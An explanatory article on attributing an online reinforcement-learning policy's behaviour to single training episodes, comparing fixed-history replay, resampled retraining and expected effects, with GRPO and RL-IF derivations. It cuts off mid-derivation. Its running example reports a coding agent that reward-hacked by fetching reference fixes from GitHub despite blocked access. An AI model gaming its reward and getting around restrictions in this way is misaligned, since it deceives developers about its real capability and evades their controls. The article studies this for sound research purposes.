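# What It Means for One Episode to Have Shaped a Policy That Generates Its Own Training Data

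## What does it mean to say that one episode shaped a policy?

Online reinforcement learning trains a computer system on its own attempts at a task. The system makes an attempt, receives a score, and changes slightly so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. Its next attempts then become the next training data. Engineers have long used this method for robots and game-playing programs, and it is now a common stage in training large language models. Researchers in data attribution, a separate field, trace a trained model's behavior back to particular pieces of its training data. Applying data attribution to online reinforcement learning means asking how much one attempt, at one moment in training, contributed to what the system became. This question is awkward because the attempt also affected which attempts came after it.

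The question matters in practice when a trained system does something its developers did not want. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes such a case. The team was training a coding agent to repair bugs in real software projects. The correct repair can be in a project's later history, so the team had removed the obvious ways to reach it. Later in training, as the model grew more capable, the agent began reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading the history with general-purpose network tools. The team stopped this with a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a network keyword. An investigator with the complete log of such a run might find the first attempt in which fetching the answer worked, and want to know whether that attempt taught the model to cheat. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure this,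 and they can disagree even if nobody has made a mistake.

### The training loop

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is usually treated as a policy, as in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far.

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. For a coding agent, it starts from a bug report and runs through dozens of turns in which the model opens files, runs commands and edits code. In the Qwen team's run, the average grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. Each episode earns a numerical reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes training against a reward model fitted to human preferences from training in domains where a program can verify the answer. Coding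 mostly falls in the second category. For short tasks, the Qwen team ran the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. For long tasks, they scored the whole attempt by whether it completed the task, with deductions for running too long or issuing malformed commands.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy task every attempt may earn it. Training algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an attempt did than expected. PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network. GRPO, a common choice for language models, estimates it from several attempts at the same task. The formula in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by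 the group's standard deviation. If the agent tries to fix one bug four times and succeeds once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

A policy-gradient update then moves the model's parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction that should raise expected reward. In effect, actions become more likely if their episode had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. Under GRPO, all the actions in an attempt share the same advantage. If the one successful attempt succeeded by fetching the answer from GitHub, the update makes the fetching more likely, along with everything else the model wrote in that attempt.

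*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO training as a cycle in which the current policy fills a buffer with a batch of experience, several updates use that batch, and the updated policy fills the next buffer. Chance affects the order of the tasks and every sampled token. The random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and a run with the same seed repeats exactly, given some care about hardware.

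An investigator usually wants to explain a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as fetching reference solutions whenever they are available. Nobody can read a disposition directly off the parameters, so investigators measure a target in its place, such as the share of 200 test tasks on which the final policy cheats.

### Influence when the data are fixed

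A claim that some training example influenced a model compares two trainings, the one that happened and one without the example. For a fixed dataset the standard form of the comparison is leave-one-out retraining: delete the example, train again on everything else, and see how far the target moves. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the classical version as

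$$\text{Inf}(z_k) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z_k)),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $\theta^*(D)$ is the model that training on it produces, and $m$ is a measurement of that model. A positive value means that the example raised the measurement. Other researchers subtract in the opposite order, so it pays to check signs before comparing results.

Retraining a large model once for every example takes far too much compute, so most of the field works on approximations that need less. These often disagree, and researchers commonly blame approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a more basic cause is that the methods estimate different quantities. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, small enough that they could compute exact answers and so rule out estimation error, and changed one part of the definition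 of influence at a time. The ranking of the training examples was significantly different when they measured the classifier's raw score for a class instead of its loss, and when they deleted an example instead of giving it extra weight.

With a fixed dataset, we still have to choose what to measure and how to intervene, but we know what the rest of the data would be. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of leave-one-out for models that may see each example only once, in a particular order. It removes the example from the single training step that used it and leaves every later batch unchanged. Those batches are known because the dataset was complete before training began.

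### Why the loop needs more than one definition

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, supplies a notation for training that produces its own data. Let $z_t$ be the $t$-th episode of a run, with its actions and its reward. The prefix $z_1, \dots, z_t$ is everything that happened up to and including that episode. The update weight $w_t$ scales how much the policy learns from it, and $F$ is the target, measured on the final policy. Training then alternates between two steps:

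$$z_t \sim K_t(\,\cdot \mid \theta_t,\; z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, w_t).$$

The current policy and the history so far determine the probabilities $K_t$ of the next episode, and the update rule $U_t$ uses that episode to produce the next policy. In the actual run, every weight is 1. Setting $w_t = 0$ means that the episode happened but the model learned nothing from it, which is one of several ways to remove an episode. This does not change the prefix, because the learning comes after the episode.

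With a fixed dataset, $\theta_t$ drops out of the first step. Rege proves that replaying and re-collecting then draw later data from the same distribution, so the only remaining choice is whether to look at the one recorded continuation or average over the possible ones. When $\theta_t$ remains in that step, a change in $w_t$ changes the next policy, which changes which episodes are likely to come next, which changes the policy after that, and so on to the end of training. Hu and colleagues call this a circular dependency between data and model.

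*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names two ways an episode influences later training. The optimization effect occurs because the episode changes the parameters, so later updates start from a different point even if their data is unchanged. The sampling effect occurs because the changed policy collects different episodes. In real systems, the sampling effect starts only with the next batch, since the same policy collects every episode in a batch and removing one doesn't change the others.

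A toy calculation shows the split. In it, the coding agent makes one decision per episode, either to fetch the reference solution or to write a fix. The probability of fetching, $p$, starts at 0.5. Fetching always earns 1, while honest work on these hard bugs earns 0. The learning rule is the one Rege uses for a two-armed bandit, a textbook problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of two options. After a rewarded choice, the log-odds of that choice go up by the learning rate divided by the probability the choice had. An unrewarded choice changes nothing. The learning rate is 0.5, and the recorded run has two episodes, with the agent fetching in both. The first raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.73, and the second raises it to 0.84.

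If we remove the learning from the first episode but replay the second as recorded, $p$ goes from 0.50 to 0.73, so the first episode accounts for 0.11 of the final tendency to cheat. But replay assumes that the agent fetches in the second episode, and an agent that learned nothing from the first fetches only half the time. If it makes its own second attempt, it ends at 0.73 if it fetches and stays at 0.50 if it works honestly. In the honest case, the first episode accounts for 0.34, about three times as much as under replay.

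### What a complete definition has to fix

Rege sets out three choices, none of which determines the others. One is the unit of attribution, which can be an item in a dataset, a single record in a buffer, a whole episode, or an occurrence, meaning one episode at a specific point in a specific run. The difference between an occurrence and a type of episode matters in a training loop because the same transcript could appear early and again much later, when the policy is different and a different stretch of training lies ahead. An investigator who points at a line in the log is asking about an occurrence.

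We also have to decide how to treat the later data. We can freeze the log, let the altered policy collect all the later data afresh, or let it collect for a few rounds and then freeze the probabilities of what follows. Published methods share a vocabulary but differ in how they handle this. Hu and colleagues, for example, score the records of a single round by their effect on that round's update. This avoids the circular dependency but leaves out each record's effect on later rounds.

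The remaining item on Rege's list is the target, which can be a property of the final policy, a property of an intermediate checkpoint, or the reward earned in training. For dispositions, this is the choice most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing. The probability of one cheating command in one context is easy to compute and differentiate, but it may change quite differently from the rate of cheating over many tasks. Li and colleagues found that attribution quality depended especially on how well the proxy they measured matched the behavior of interest.

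A fourth choice is which random outcomes to hold fixed. Rege treats this as a question of how much history to condition on, and his own definition holds the prefix fixed and averages over everything after it. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) distinguish, for ordinary training, between how this specific model would have come out with different data and how a newly trained model would come out on average. The answer for the specific model can be very different from the average, even when the average is clear.

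Results can vary so much between seeds that a single comparison can't isolate the effect of one episode. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used GRPO to reinforce a planted habit in a small language model, which was to answer one nonsense word with another. Three runs that differed only in their seeds showed the habit on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. If the original run had scored 70 percent and a run without some episode had scored 40, chance would explain the gap as well as the missing episode would. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ranked blocks of ordinary training text by their influence on a model learning arithmetic. The rankings predicted the results of retraining well over short stretches of training, but rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated between runs with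 different seeds or settings, with correlations from −0.01 to +0.09.

Take an occurrence as the unit and a property $F$ of the final policy as the target, and the two remaining choices produce three candidate definitions of what an episode did:

- Fixed-history replay is the actual $F$ minus the $F$ obtained by repeating the recorded updates with $w_t = 0$ and every later episode exactly as recorded.
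- Resampled retraining is the actual $F$ minus the $F$ obtained by continuing from the prefix with $w_t = 0$ while the altered policy collects its own later episodes.
- The expected effect over seeds is the average difference in $F$ between training with the episode and training without it, over the random choices made either from that episode on or in whole runs.

For the first episode of the toy run, replay gives an effect of 0.11, and resampled retraining gives either 0.11 or 0.34, depending on one draw. The agent ends at 0.81 on average if it learns from the episode and at 0.62 if it does not, so the expected effect from that episode on is about 0.2.

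## What does replaying the recorded history without the episode measure?

Fixed-history replay gave an effect of 0.11 for the first episode of the toy run. This was easy to calculate because each update used one episode, so removing it only required setting its weight to zero. In group-based training, an episode also affects the scores of the other attempts in its group, so "without the episode" can mean several different updates.

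### Ways to take an episode out

Suppose the coding agent attempts one bug eight times. One attempt fetches the reference solution and earns 1, while seven honest attempts earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. What the model would learn from the group depends on how we remove the success:

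| Treatment of the successful attempt | Advantage in its place | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left in (the actual run) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Update weight set to zero | none | −0.38 |
| Removed, statistics recomputed over seven | none | 0 |
| Replaced by a new attempt that fails | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced by a new attempt that succeeds | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Kept, with its reward changed to 0 | 0 | 0 |

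If the removed attempt gets zero weight, the model still learns from seven negative advantages, which are negative only because that attempt raised the group's mean, so some of its effect stays in the update. In a simplified agent that can only fetch or work honestly, discouraging honest work encourages fetching. If this agent fetches with probability $p$, the seven failures supply a share $p$ of the group's total push toward fetching. At $p = 1/8$, removing the only cheating attempt still leaves an eighth of that push. A language model has far more than two options, so the probability it takes from seven failed repairs spreads over everything else it might write, and less of it probably reaches fetching.

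Recomputing the statistics over the remaining seven attempts, which all failed, leaves no training signal, at least in setups like Nautiyal's, which have no separate penalty for drifting away from an earlier model. Recomputing can also increase the influence of other attempts. If two of the eight had cheated successfully, each would have an advantage of +1.73. Removing one and recomputing would raise the other's advantage to +2.45, so the model would learn more from the remaining cheat.

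Replacing the attempt with a new one from the same policy compares the original with what the agent typically did at that stage. If the new attempt also fetches the solution, the model learns almost the same thing and the measured effect is close to zero. The result depends on a random draw, so a single replacement provides little evidence.

Editing the reward to zero keeps the attempt in the training data. In the group with one success, this has the same result as recomputation, because the model also learns nothing from eight zero rewards. In the group with two successes, the edited attempt becomes one of seven failures and gets an advantage of −0.38, so the model learns to avoid it. Deleting the attempt would not directly train the model toward or away from it.

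Rege gives the episode zero weight and describes this as the standard convention in influence-function-style attribution. A filter has the same effect in practice if it acts after the advantages are computed. For example, *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) waits until just before the optimizer step to drop attempts whose gradients point against the average of their mini-batch.

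Even setting an episode's weight to zero requires some care. Liu and colleagues made 20 PPO passes over each batch for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, so zeroing a record in one pass would leave it in the other 19. Many training setups also shrink a batch's gradient when the gradient's length exceeds a limit. If one episode supplied most of that length, removing it increases the other episodes' effect on the update.

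### The replay procedure

Given a decision about removal, here zero weight, a replay has four steps:

1. Restore the parameters and the optimizer's internal state from just before the update that used the episode.
2. Redo that update with the episode's weight at zero.
3. Redo every later update on the recorded episodes, in the recorded order and with the recorded learning rates.
4. Measure the target on the resulting policy and subtract it from the target's value in the actual run.

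The optimizer's state matters because common optimizers such as Adam scale each step by running averages of past gradients. To redo an update, we compute its gradient again at the parameters the replay has reached. If we added the recorded parameter changes instead, we would miss how removing the episode changes the later steps.

Writing $\tilde\theta$ for the replayed parameters, the effect of episode $t$ in a run of $T$ episodes is

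$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, 0), \qquad \tilde\theta_{s+1} = U_s(\tilde\theta_s, z_s, 1)\ \text{ for } s > t,$$

$$\Delta^{\text{rep}}_t = F(\theta_{T+1}) - F(\tilde\theta_{T+1}).$$

The recorded episodes $z_s$ are the same in both runs. There is also an infinitesimal version, which measures how the target responds to a slight change in the episode's weight. For plain gradient descent with one episode per update, it is

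$$\left.\frac{\partial F(\theta_{T+1})}{\partial w_t}\right|_{w_t=1} = -\eta_t\, \nabla F(\theta_{T+1})^\top (I - \eta_T H_T)\cdots(I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1})\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ is the loss that training minimizes, and $H_s$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on episode $s$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The episode's gradient gives the parameters an initial push. Each later update multiplies that push by a factor $I - \eta_s H_s$, which can shrink, stretch or turn it. At the end, $\nabla F$ converts what remains into a change in the target.

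The toy run needs only one such factor. Its second update shrinks the first episode's push to 0.82 of its original size, which gives a derivative of 0.108. The exact replay effect is 0.112. The two values are close here because the run is short and smooth, but a derivative describes only small changes in weight, and removing an episode changes its weight from 1 to 0.

A replay needs a complete log. For each step an agent takes in a PPO run, Hu and colleagues list the state, the action, the reward, the action's log-probability, the estimated value and the advantage. Real logs may contain much less. Nautiyal's logs contained hashes (short fingerprints) of the model's responses instead of their text, so he had to run his response-level analysis on new responses generated from a saved checkpoint.

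### From ordinary datasets to training loops

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) wanted to find harmful examples in ordinary datasets without expert help. They defined a "counterfactual SGD", a second run of stochastic gradient descent from the same initial parameters and through the same batches, but with one example left out every time it was used. They still divided by the original batch size, so leaving the example out was equivalent to giving it zero weight and keeping the other examples' weights unchanged.

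Replaying the history exactly takes one extra training run per example. Hara and colleagues did this for datasets of 200 examples to check their estimates. For larger datasets they used the derivative, which they could compute for every example in a single backward pass. Their algorithm stores the batch, learning rate and parameters at each step. It then starts from the gradient of the target at the final model and works back through the run, multiplying by each step's $I - \eta H$ factor. At every step, the inner product of the result with an example's gradient gives that example's score.

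Wang and colleagues tied the definition to a single step of training because the classical influence function depends only on the final model. It therefore gives two identical examples the same score even if training used one at the start and the other at the end. Under replay, their scores can differ a lot. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts come later than if few do. In a language model with 410 million parameters, they estimated that influence was high very briefly at the start of training, low for a long stretch after that, and rising toward the end.

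In both of these cases the dataset was fixed. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Liu, Hu, Zhao and Ma, extends the definition to a setting where the dataset is not fixed. It defines a replay-based leave-one-out score that keeps the recorded batches fixed across several rounds of training. The researchers state explicitly that the score isolates optimization effects, and they report that it correlates strongly with actual leave-one-out retraining. They are four of the six researchers behind RL-IF. The optimization-only version of RL-IF is essentially the derivative above, computed over the rounds of a PPO run.

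### When the recorded episodes no longer fit the policy

Replaying a fixed dataset raises no question about where the data came from, but policy-gradient algorithms assume that the policy being trained, or a recent version of it, collected the episodes. In a replay without the episode, that assumption fails from the next batch on.

PPO multiplies each advantage by a probability ratio, which is the current probability of the recorded action divided by its probability when the agent took it. In the actual run, this ratio is about 1 at the start of each round because the policy has just collected the batch. PPO also clips the ratio, so once an action with a positive advantage has become, say, 20 percent more likely than when it was recorded, making it more likely still doesn't improve the objective. Suppose the recorded policy ran an honest debugging command with probability 0.10, and the replayed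 policy, which never learned from the cheat, runs it with probability 0.13. The ratio is then 1.3 before the round's first update. The actual policy may have learned from that command if it earned a positive advantage, but clipping prevents the replayed policy from doing so.

We could avoid this by putting the replayed policy's own probability in the denominator, which resets the ratio to 1. But then we treat the episodes as if the replayed policy had collected them. The stored advantages have a similar problem. They compare each attempt with the recorded policy's expected reward, and the replayed policy may be better or worse at the task.

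Choices like these can noticeably change the measured effect. The learning rule in the toy run divides by the probability of the chosen action. For the second fetch, the replay above used the replayed policy's probability of 0.50. With the recorded probability of 0.73, the second update would be smaller, and the replayed agent would end at 0.66 instead of 0.73. The first episode's effect would be 0.18 instead of 0.11. Both calculations replay the same two episodes, so anyone who reports a replay effect should say which probability they used.

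This mismatch also occurs in ordinary training. The documentation of verl, a library for reinforcement learning with language models, treats training on episodes from earlier policy versions as an off-policy problem that needs correcting, and lists numerical precision and delayed updates as other causes. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem in RINSE, a filtering method they built on RL-IF. RINSE collects up to five rounds of data, scores every record and discards the most harmful ones, then returns to the starting policy and retrains on the rest. Because this retraining is off-policy, they adjusted its objective to limit how far the policy drifts. They also avoided clipping, since its sharp boundary doesn't suit an estimate based on derivatives. When they tried windows of one to ten rounds, the benefit leveled off at around five, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse.

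### An exact replay of a driving agent

Q-learning, an older kind of reinforcement learning, avoids the problem with ratios. The agent keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. An update moves one entry toward the reward received plus the slightly discounted value of the best next action. The update is the same whichever policy chose the original action, so recorded experience remains usable after the table changes.

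Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, used this to replay the training log of a simulated driving agent. They asked how the agent's decisions depended on its bad experiences, such as leaving the road or driving too close to a pedestrian. Starting from the same initial table, they replayed the log in three ways. The first replay kept every update and reproduced the trained table exactly, which checked the procedure. The second skipped the bad experiences, and the third kept them but erased their penalties. All three used the step sizes from the log but recomputed the updates' target values.

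The hardest task was a 232-meter loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The agent with its full history reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the edited agents reached it from none. In an easier task with the pedestrian, the full agent succeeded 34 times, the agent without the bad experiences 32 times, and the agent with the penalties erased 10 times. So erasing the penalty from a bad episode can hurt an agent much more than removing the episode altogether.

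I would be more careful with the zeros on the hardest task.

The bad experiences made up 22 percent of the updates in the log. The researchers didn't remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the collapse may come from the number of updates removed. They also trained each stage only once.

Irfan and colleagues' results for single decisions are more convincing. At one junction, the trained agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead, by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, going straight from the same situation had taken it off the road. When they skipped that update and replayed the rest, the agent chose to go straight. When they erased only the penalty, it still chose to brake, by a margin of 0.48. They also examined 47 decisions that came shortly before an edited agent failed. For 46 of them, they found a small group of bad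 experiences that, when removed or neutralized, switched the trained agent to the failing agent's choice. For 25 decisions, a single experience was enough.

The agent's first update for any situation and action overwrites the initial value completely, and later updates move the value by smaller and smaller fractions. If a replay keeps the logged step sizes but skips the first update, part of the arbitrary initial value remains, because the second update moves the value only about two-thirds of the way to its target. In a small cliff-walking problem, skipping the bad experiences left the value of stepping off the cliff at its initial 0, compared with −109 in the trained table, and the agent kept falling until time ran out.

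Irfan and colleagues note that their replay shows the effect of editing a fixed log, whereas real retraining would also have changed how the agent explored and when its rule-based teacher stepped in. An agent that had learned nothing from episode 435 might well have driven off the road at the same junction a few episodes later and learned the lesson then. The log can't include that second accident if the actual agent never had it.

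### Stopping after one round

This gap doesn't arise if the replay ends before the agent collects any new data. Hu and colleagues stay within a single PPO round and score a record by the inner product of two gradients, one of the record's own training loss and one of the target, summed over the round's updates. This replaces every $I - \eta H$ factor in the formula above with $I$, as if later updates left the record's initial effect on the parameters unchanged. They stopped at one round because sampling is random and can't be differentiated, and they expected that the errors from ignoring it could compound from round to round.

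Scores of this kind can still show how a behavior forms. In a highway driving simulation, Hu and colleagues tracked which records most encouraged the agent to slow down behind another car. Early in training, these were records from almost any situation in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly. Later, they came from situations similar to the target one. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. Hu and colleagues also found that the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages, such as a high positive advantage for a poor move.

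But a single round can misrepresent an episode's longer-term effect. In a lunar-landing game, Liu and colleagues found that some records that looked harmful within one round were beneficial over several. They also found that one-round scores tend to overrate records from late in an episode.

### The case for replay, and its limits

Replay is practical because it is deterministic, apart from small hardware effects, so one run is enough. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues let the altered policy collect new data, they averaged results over 32 retrainings for each set of records they removed. Replay also needs no new episodes, which for a coding agent avoids dozens of turns of generation and testing per attempt. And it concerns the run that happened, which is usually what an investigator with a log and a misbehaving model wants to understand.

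The objection is that the altered policy might never have produced the history we feed it. The second fetch in the toy run was a mild case, and the problem gets worse in long runs. Suppose that removing an early cheat makes each of 200 later cheating attempts just 2 percent less likely. The full sequence of 200 attempts then becomes about 57 times less likely. Removing the episode can make some histories much less likely relative to others, but replay still uses the one that happened. Low probability alone isn't the problem, since any exact sequence of thousands of episodes is extremely improbable even for the policy that produced it.

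Replay holds the later data fixed to isolate the optimization effect, which researchers in causal inference call a controlled direct effect. This quantity is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for the total effect. It is the right one for a developer who plans to clean a log and retrain on the remainder, because that developer will actually carry out the replay. RINSE cleans and retrains in this way, and on six standard benchmarks it needed on average 42.8 percent fewer newly collected batches than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

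This measurement is less useful to an investigator who has found the first successful cheat in a log. If hundreds more follow, a replay that omits the first still trains on the rest, and the final policy will probably cheat almost as much as the original. The first cheat then gets a score near zero, even if the agent would never have tried the later ones without it.

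## What changes if the policy collects new episodes after the removal?

Resampled retraining discards the rest of the log, which replay keeps. We go back to the moment of the episode, stop the model from learning from it, and continue training on new episodes that the altered policy generates.

The distinction is older than data attribution for reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) drew it for the system that placed ads on Bing's search pages. We can test a new image classifier on old images because the classifier doesn't affect which images exist. Bottou and colleagues explain that this kind of replay works only if we know every causal step between the change we make and the quantity we measure. Advertising doesn't meet that condition, because if the system scores ads differently, people see different ads, their clicks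 change in ways nobody can compute in advance, and those clicks become later training data.

They still found it useful to estimate how the system would have performed with different reserves (the minimum scores an ad needs for a given position) "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The estimates came from 22 million result pages on which they had varied the reserves at random, and closely matched measurements from a separate set of pages with reserves about 18 percent lower. For the case in which advertisers do react, they derived a formula that adds the direct effect of a change to the effect of the new bids it prompts. The formula assumes that the change is tiny and that the advertisers have settled into a new equilibrium. A policy in training keeps changing, so we need a definition that follows the reaction one round at a time.

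### Rege's definition

Rege, who credits Bottou and colleagues with this broader perspective, calls his version the conditional interventional target. As a procedure, it would begin like a replay, by redoing the update that used episode $t$ with $w_t = 0$. After that:

1. Let the resulting policy collect the next episode and learn from it as usual, and continue like this to the end of training.
2. Measure the target on the final policy.
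3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with fresh random numbers and take the average.
4. Do the whole procedure again with $w_t = 1$, and subtract the first average from the second.

Let $h$ be the prefix $z_1, \dots, z_t$, and let $c$ be a continuation, meaning one complete sequence of later episodes that training might produce. Then

$$\Psi(w) = \sum_c Q_w(c \mid h)\, G_w(c), \qquad \Delta^{\text{res}}_t = \Psi(1) - \Psi(0).$$

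Here $Q_w(c \mid h)$ is the probability that training continues with $c$ after $h$ if episode $t$ has weight $w$, and $G_w(c)$ is the target's value on the final policy if training continues with $c$. The order of subtraction is the reverse of Rege's and matches the replay effect.

The weight appears in the sum through both $G$ and $Q$. Its effect on $G$ is the optimization effect, and its effect on $Q$ is the sampling effect. Replay includes only the optimization effect for the one continuation in the log.

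Both $\Psi(1)$ and $\Psi(0)$ are averages, so the calculation doesn't use the investigator's actual final policy. In the toy run the agent ended at 0.84, but the comparison uses 0.81, the average over its possible second episodes. A single retraining gives one draw from the distribution whose mean is $\Psi(0)$. When averaged, resampled retraining gives the same quantity as the expected effect over seeds from the episode onward.

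$Q$ depends on everything that helps to produce later episodes, including the task order, the software projects, the network and, strictly speaking, the people running the training. The Qwen team added its blocking rule because the agent had begun trying to access the repository. If the agent had never learned from its first cheat, it might have started doing this later, and the team might have added the rule later or not at all. An investigator could impose the rule on the altered run at the recorded time, or only once the agent's behavior would have prompted the team to add it. These choices can give different answers, so the investigator should state which one they made when reporting the effect, as Bottou and colleagues did when they specified that nobody reacts.

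### How much of the past to keep

The model learns from an episode only after producing it, so the probability of the prefix $h$ is the same for every value of the episode's weight $w_t$. This makes it fair to compare what happens after $h$ with and without the removal.

Bottou and colleagues also rely on the principle that causes come before their effects. They unroll a feedback loop into a chain, with a separate copy of the system for each page it serves. We can unroll training in the same way by drawing a separate policy for each round, so that every arrow points forward in time instead of looping between one policy and one dataset.

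The argument depends on how we remove the episode. If we suppose that the agent made a different attempt, or none, the two sides no longer share a prefix up to episode $t$, and the comparison has to start one episode earlier. The other episodes in the cheat's batch stay as they were, even those logged after it, so the prefix effectively runs to the end of the batch.

We can choose how much of the history to hold fixed. If we hold every later episode fixed as well, the only continuation left is the recorded one, $c$. Its probability no longer matters, and $\Psi(1) - \Psi(0)$ becomes $G_1(c) - G_0(c)$, which is the replay effect.

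Now suppose the cheat was episode 500 and we take only the first 400 episodes as given. In most of the ways training could have gone from there, episode 500 is something else, perhaps an honest repair of another bug. Setting $w_{500}$ to zero then removes whatever comes 500th. Averaged over all possible prefixes, this gives what Rege calls a slot-level influence, which measures how much the final policy depends on learning at that position in the run. That might help someone plan a learning-rate schedule, but it doesn't measure the influence of the cheat. Only taking the first 500 episodes as given identifies the cheat and still leaves everything after it free to change.

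### Splitting the effect with the product rule

For a small change in the weight, we can separate the two ways in which $w$ enters the sum. Each term of $\Psi$ is a product of two quantities that depend on $w$, so we differentiate with the product rule. Writing a prime for the derivative with respect to $w$, we get

$$\Psi'(1) = \sum_c Q_1(c \mid h)\, G_1'(c) \;+\; \sum_c Q_1'(c \mid h)\, G_1(c).$$

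In the first sum, $G_1'(c)$ is the rate at which the target changes with the weight if the later episodes are exactly $c$. For the recorded continuation, this rate is the infinitesimal replay effect. The sum averages the rate over all the continuations that could have followed the prefix in unaltered training, so Rege calls the sum conditional expected replay. It can differ from the replay effect of the actual log because that log may be unusual.

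In the second sum, $Q_1'(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which a continuation becomes more likely as the weight increases. It is positive for continuations that learning from the episode makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If learning from the first cheat makes continuations full of cheating more likely, and those continuations end in a policy that cheats more, the sum is positive. The sum contains everything that replay would miss even if we could replay every possible log.

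Probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes $Q_1'$ add up to zero, and we can subtract any constant from $G_1(c)$ without changing the second sum. Rege subtracts the target's value right after the update on episode $t$:

$$\sum_c Q_1'(c \mid h)\,\big[\,G_1(c) - F(\theta_{t+1})\,\big].$$

In this form, the term works like a covariance between how much more likely a future becomes and how far that future moves the target.

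The term is zero if the policy has no effect on later data, as with a fixed dataset. It is also zero if every continuation leads to the same value of the target, or if the gains and losses cancel. The term therefore depends on which target we measure. For example, learning from a cheat might also teach the agent to open the test files first, which would change all its later episodes. If this habit doesn't affect whether the final policy cheats, the change in data adds nothing to the effect on cheating, though it could add a lot to the effect on speed.

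In the toy run, $\Psi'(1)$ is 0.154, of which expected replay contributes 0.132 and the change in futures 0.022.

The effect splits cleanly into a learning part and a data part only for small changes in the episode's weight. If we remove the whole episode, learning and data change together, and the size of each part depends on which one we change first. The full effect of the first episode in the toy run is 0.20. The change in data accounts for 0.05 of that if we measure it on an agent that skipped the episode, but 0.03 if we measure it on an agent that learned from it. Anyone who reports how much of a removal's effect came from the change in data should also report which part was changed first.

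Rege also divides the second term by round. The contribution of a later round $s$, given the history up to that point, is

$$\Xi_s = \sum_{z} \big(\nabla_\theta K_s(z)^\top\, \Gamma_s\big)\,\big(V_{s+1}(z) - V_s\big),$$

and the expected contributions of all later rounds add up to the whole term. $\Gamma_s$ is the rate at which the parameters in round $s$ change with the weight of episode $t$. Multiplying it by the gradient of $K_s(z)$ gives the resulting change in the probability that the next episode is $z$. $V_s$ is the final value of the target that we would expect before round $s$, and $V_{s+1}(z)$ is what we would expect once $z$ has happened.

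A round contributes only if the early cheat still affects the parameters, that effect changes what the agent tries next, and what the agent tries next affects how training ends. If the agent already cheats on nearly every task, its next attempt will almost certainly be a cheat anyway, and adding or removing one cheat hardly changes the outcome.

### The same split in the parameters

Nobody can list all the possible futures of a real training run. Liu and colleagues instead follow the parameters of the run that happened. They define a quantity called RL-LOO, for leave-one-out in reinforcement learning:

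$$\text{RL-LOO}(z^*; f) = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T).$$

Here $z^*$ is one record (a state and an action) in one minibatch, the part of a batch that a single optimizer step uses. $\tilde\theta_T$ is the final policy after retraining without $z^*$, with the removal allowed to change the data collected later. The subtraction is in the opposite order from that in $\Delta^{\text{res}}$, so a record that raised the target gets a negative score. Liu and colleagues' target is the negative of a measure of reward, so a negative score marks a harmful record. Their formula doesn't specify whether to compare single runs or averages, but they averaged over many retrainings in their experiments.

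RL-IF estimates RL-LOO without retraining. It tracks $\Delta$, the rate at which the parameters shift as we reduce the record's weight. Right after the step that used the record, $\Delta$ is $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z^*)$, where $b$ is the size of the minibatch. This is the record's own contribution to the step with its sign reversed. In any later round $t$, let $\Delta_j$ be the shift after $j$ optimizer steps, so that $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the start of the round. Then

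$$\Delta_j = B_j\,\Delta_0 + A_j\,\Delta_{j-1},$$

where

$$B_j = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x} g(x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x \mid \theta_t)^\top, \qquad A_j = I - \frac{\eta_t}{b}H_j.$$

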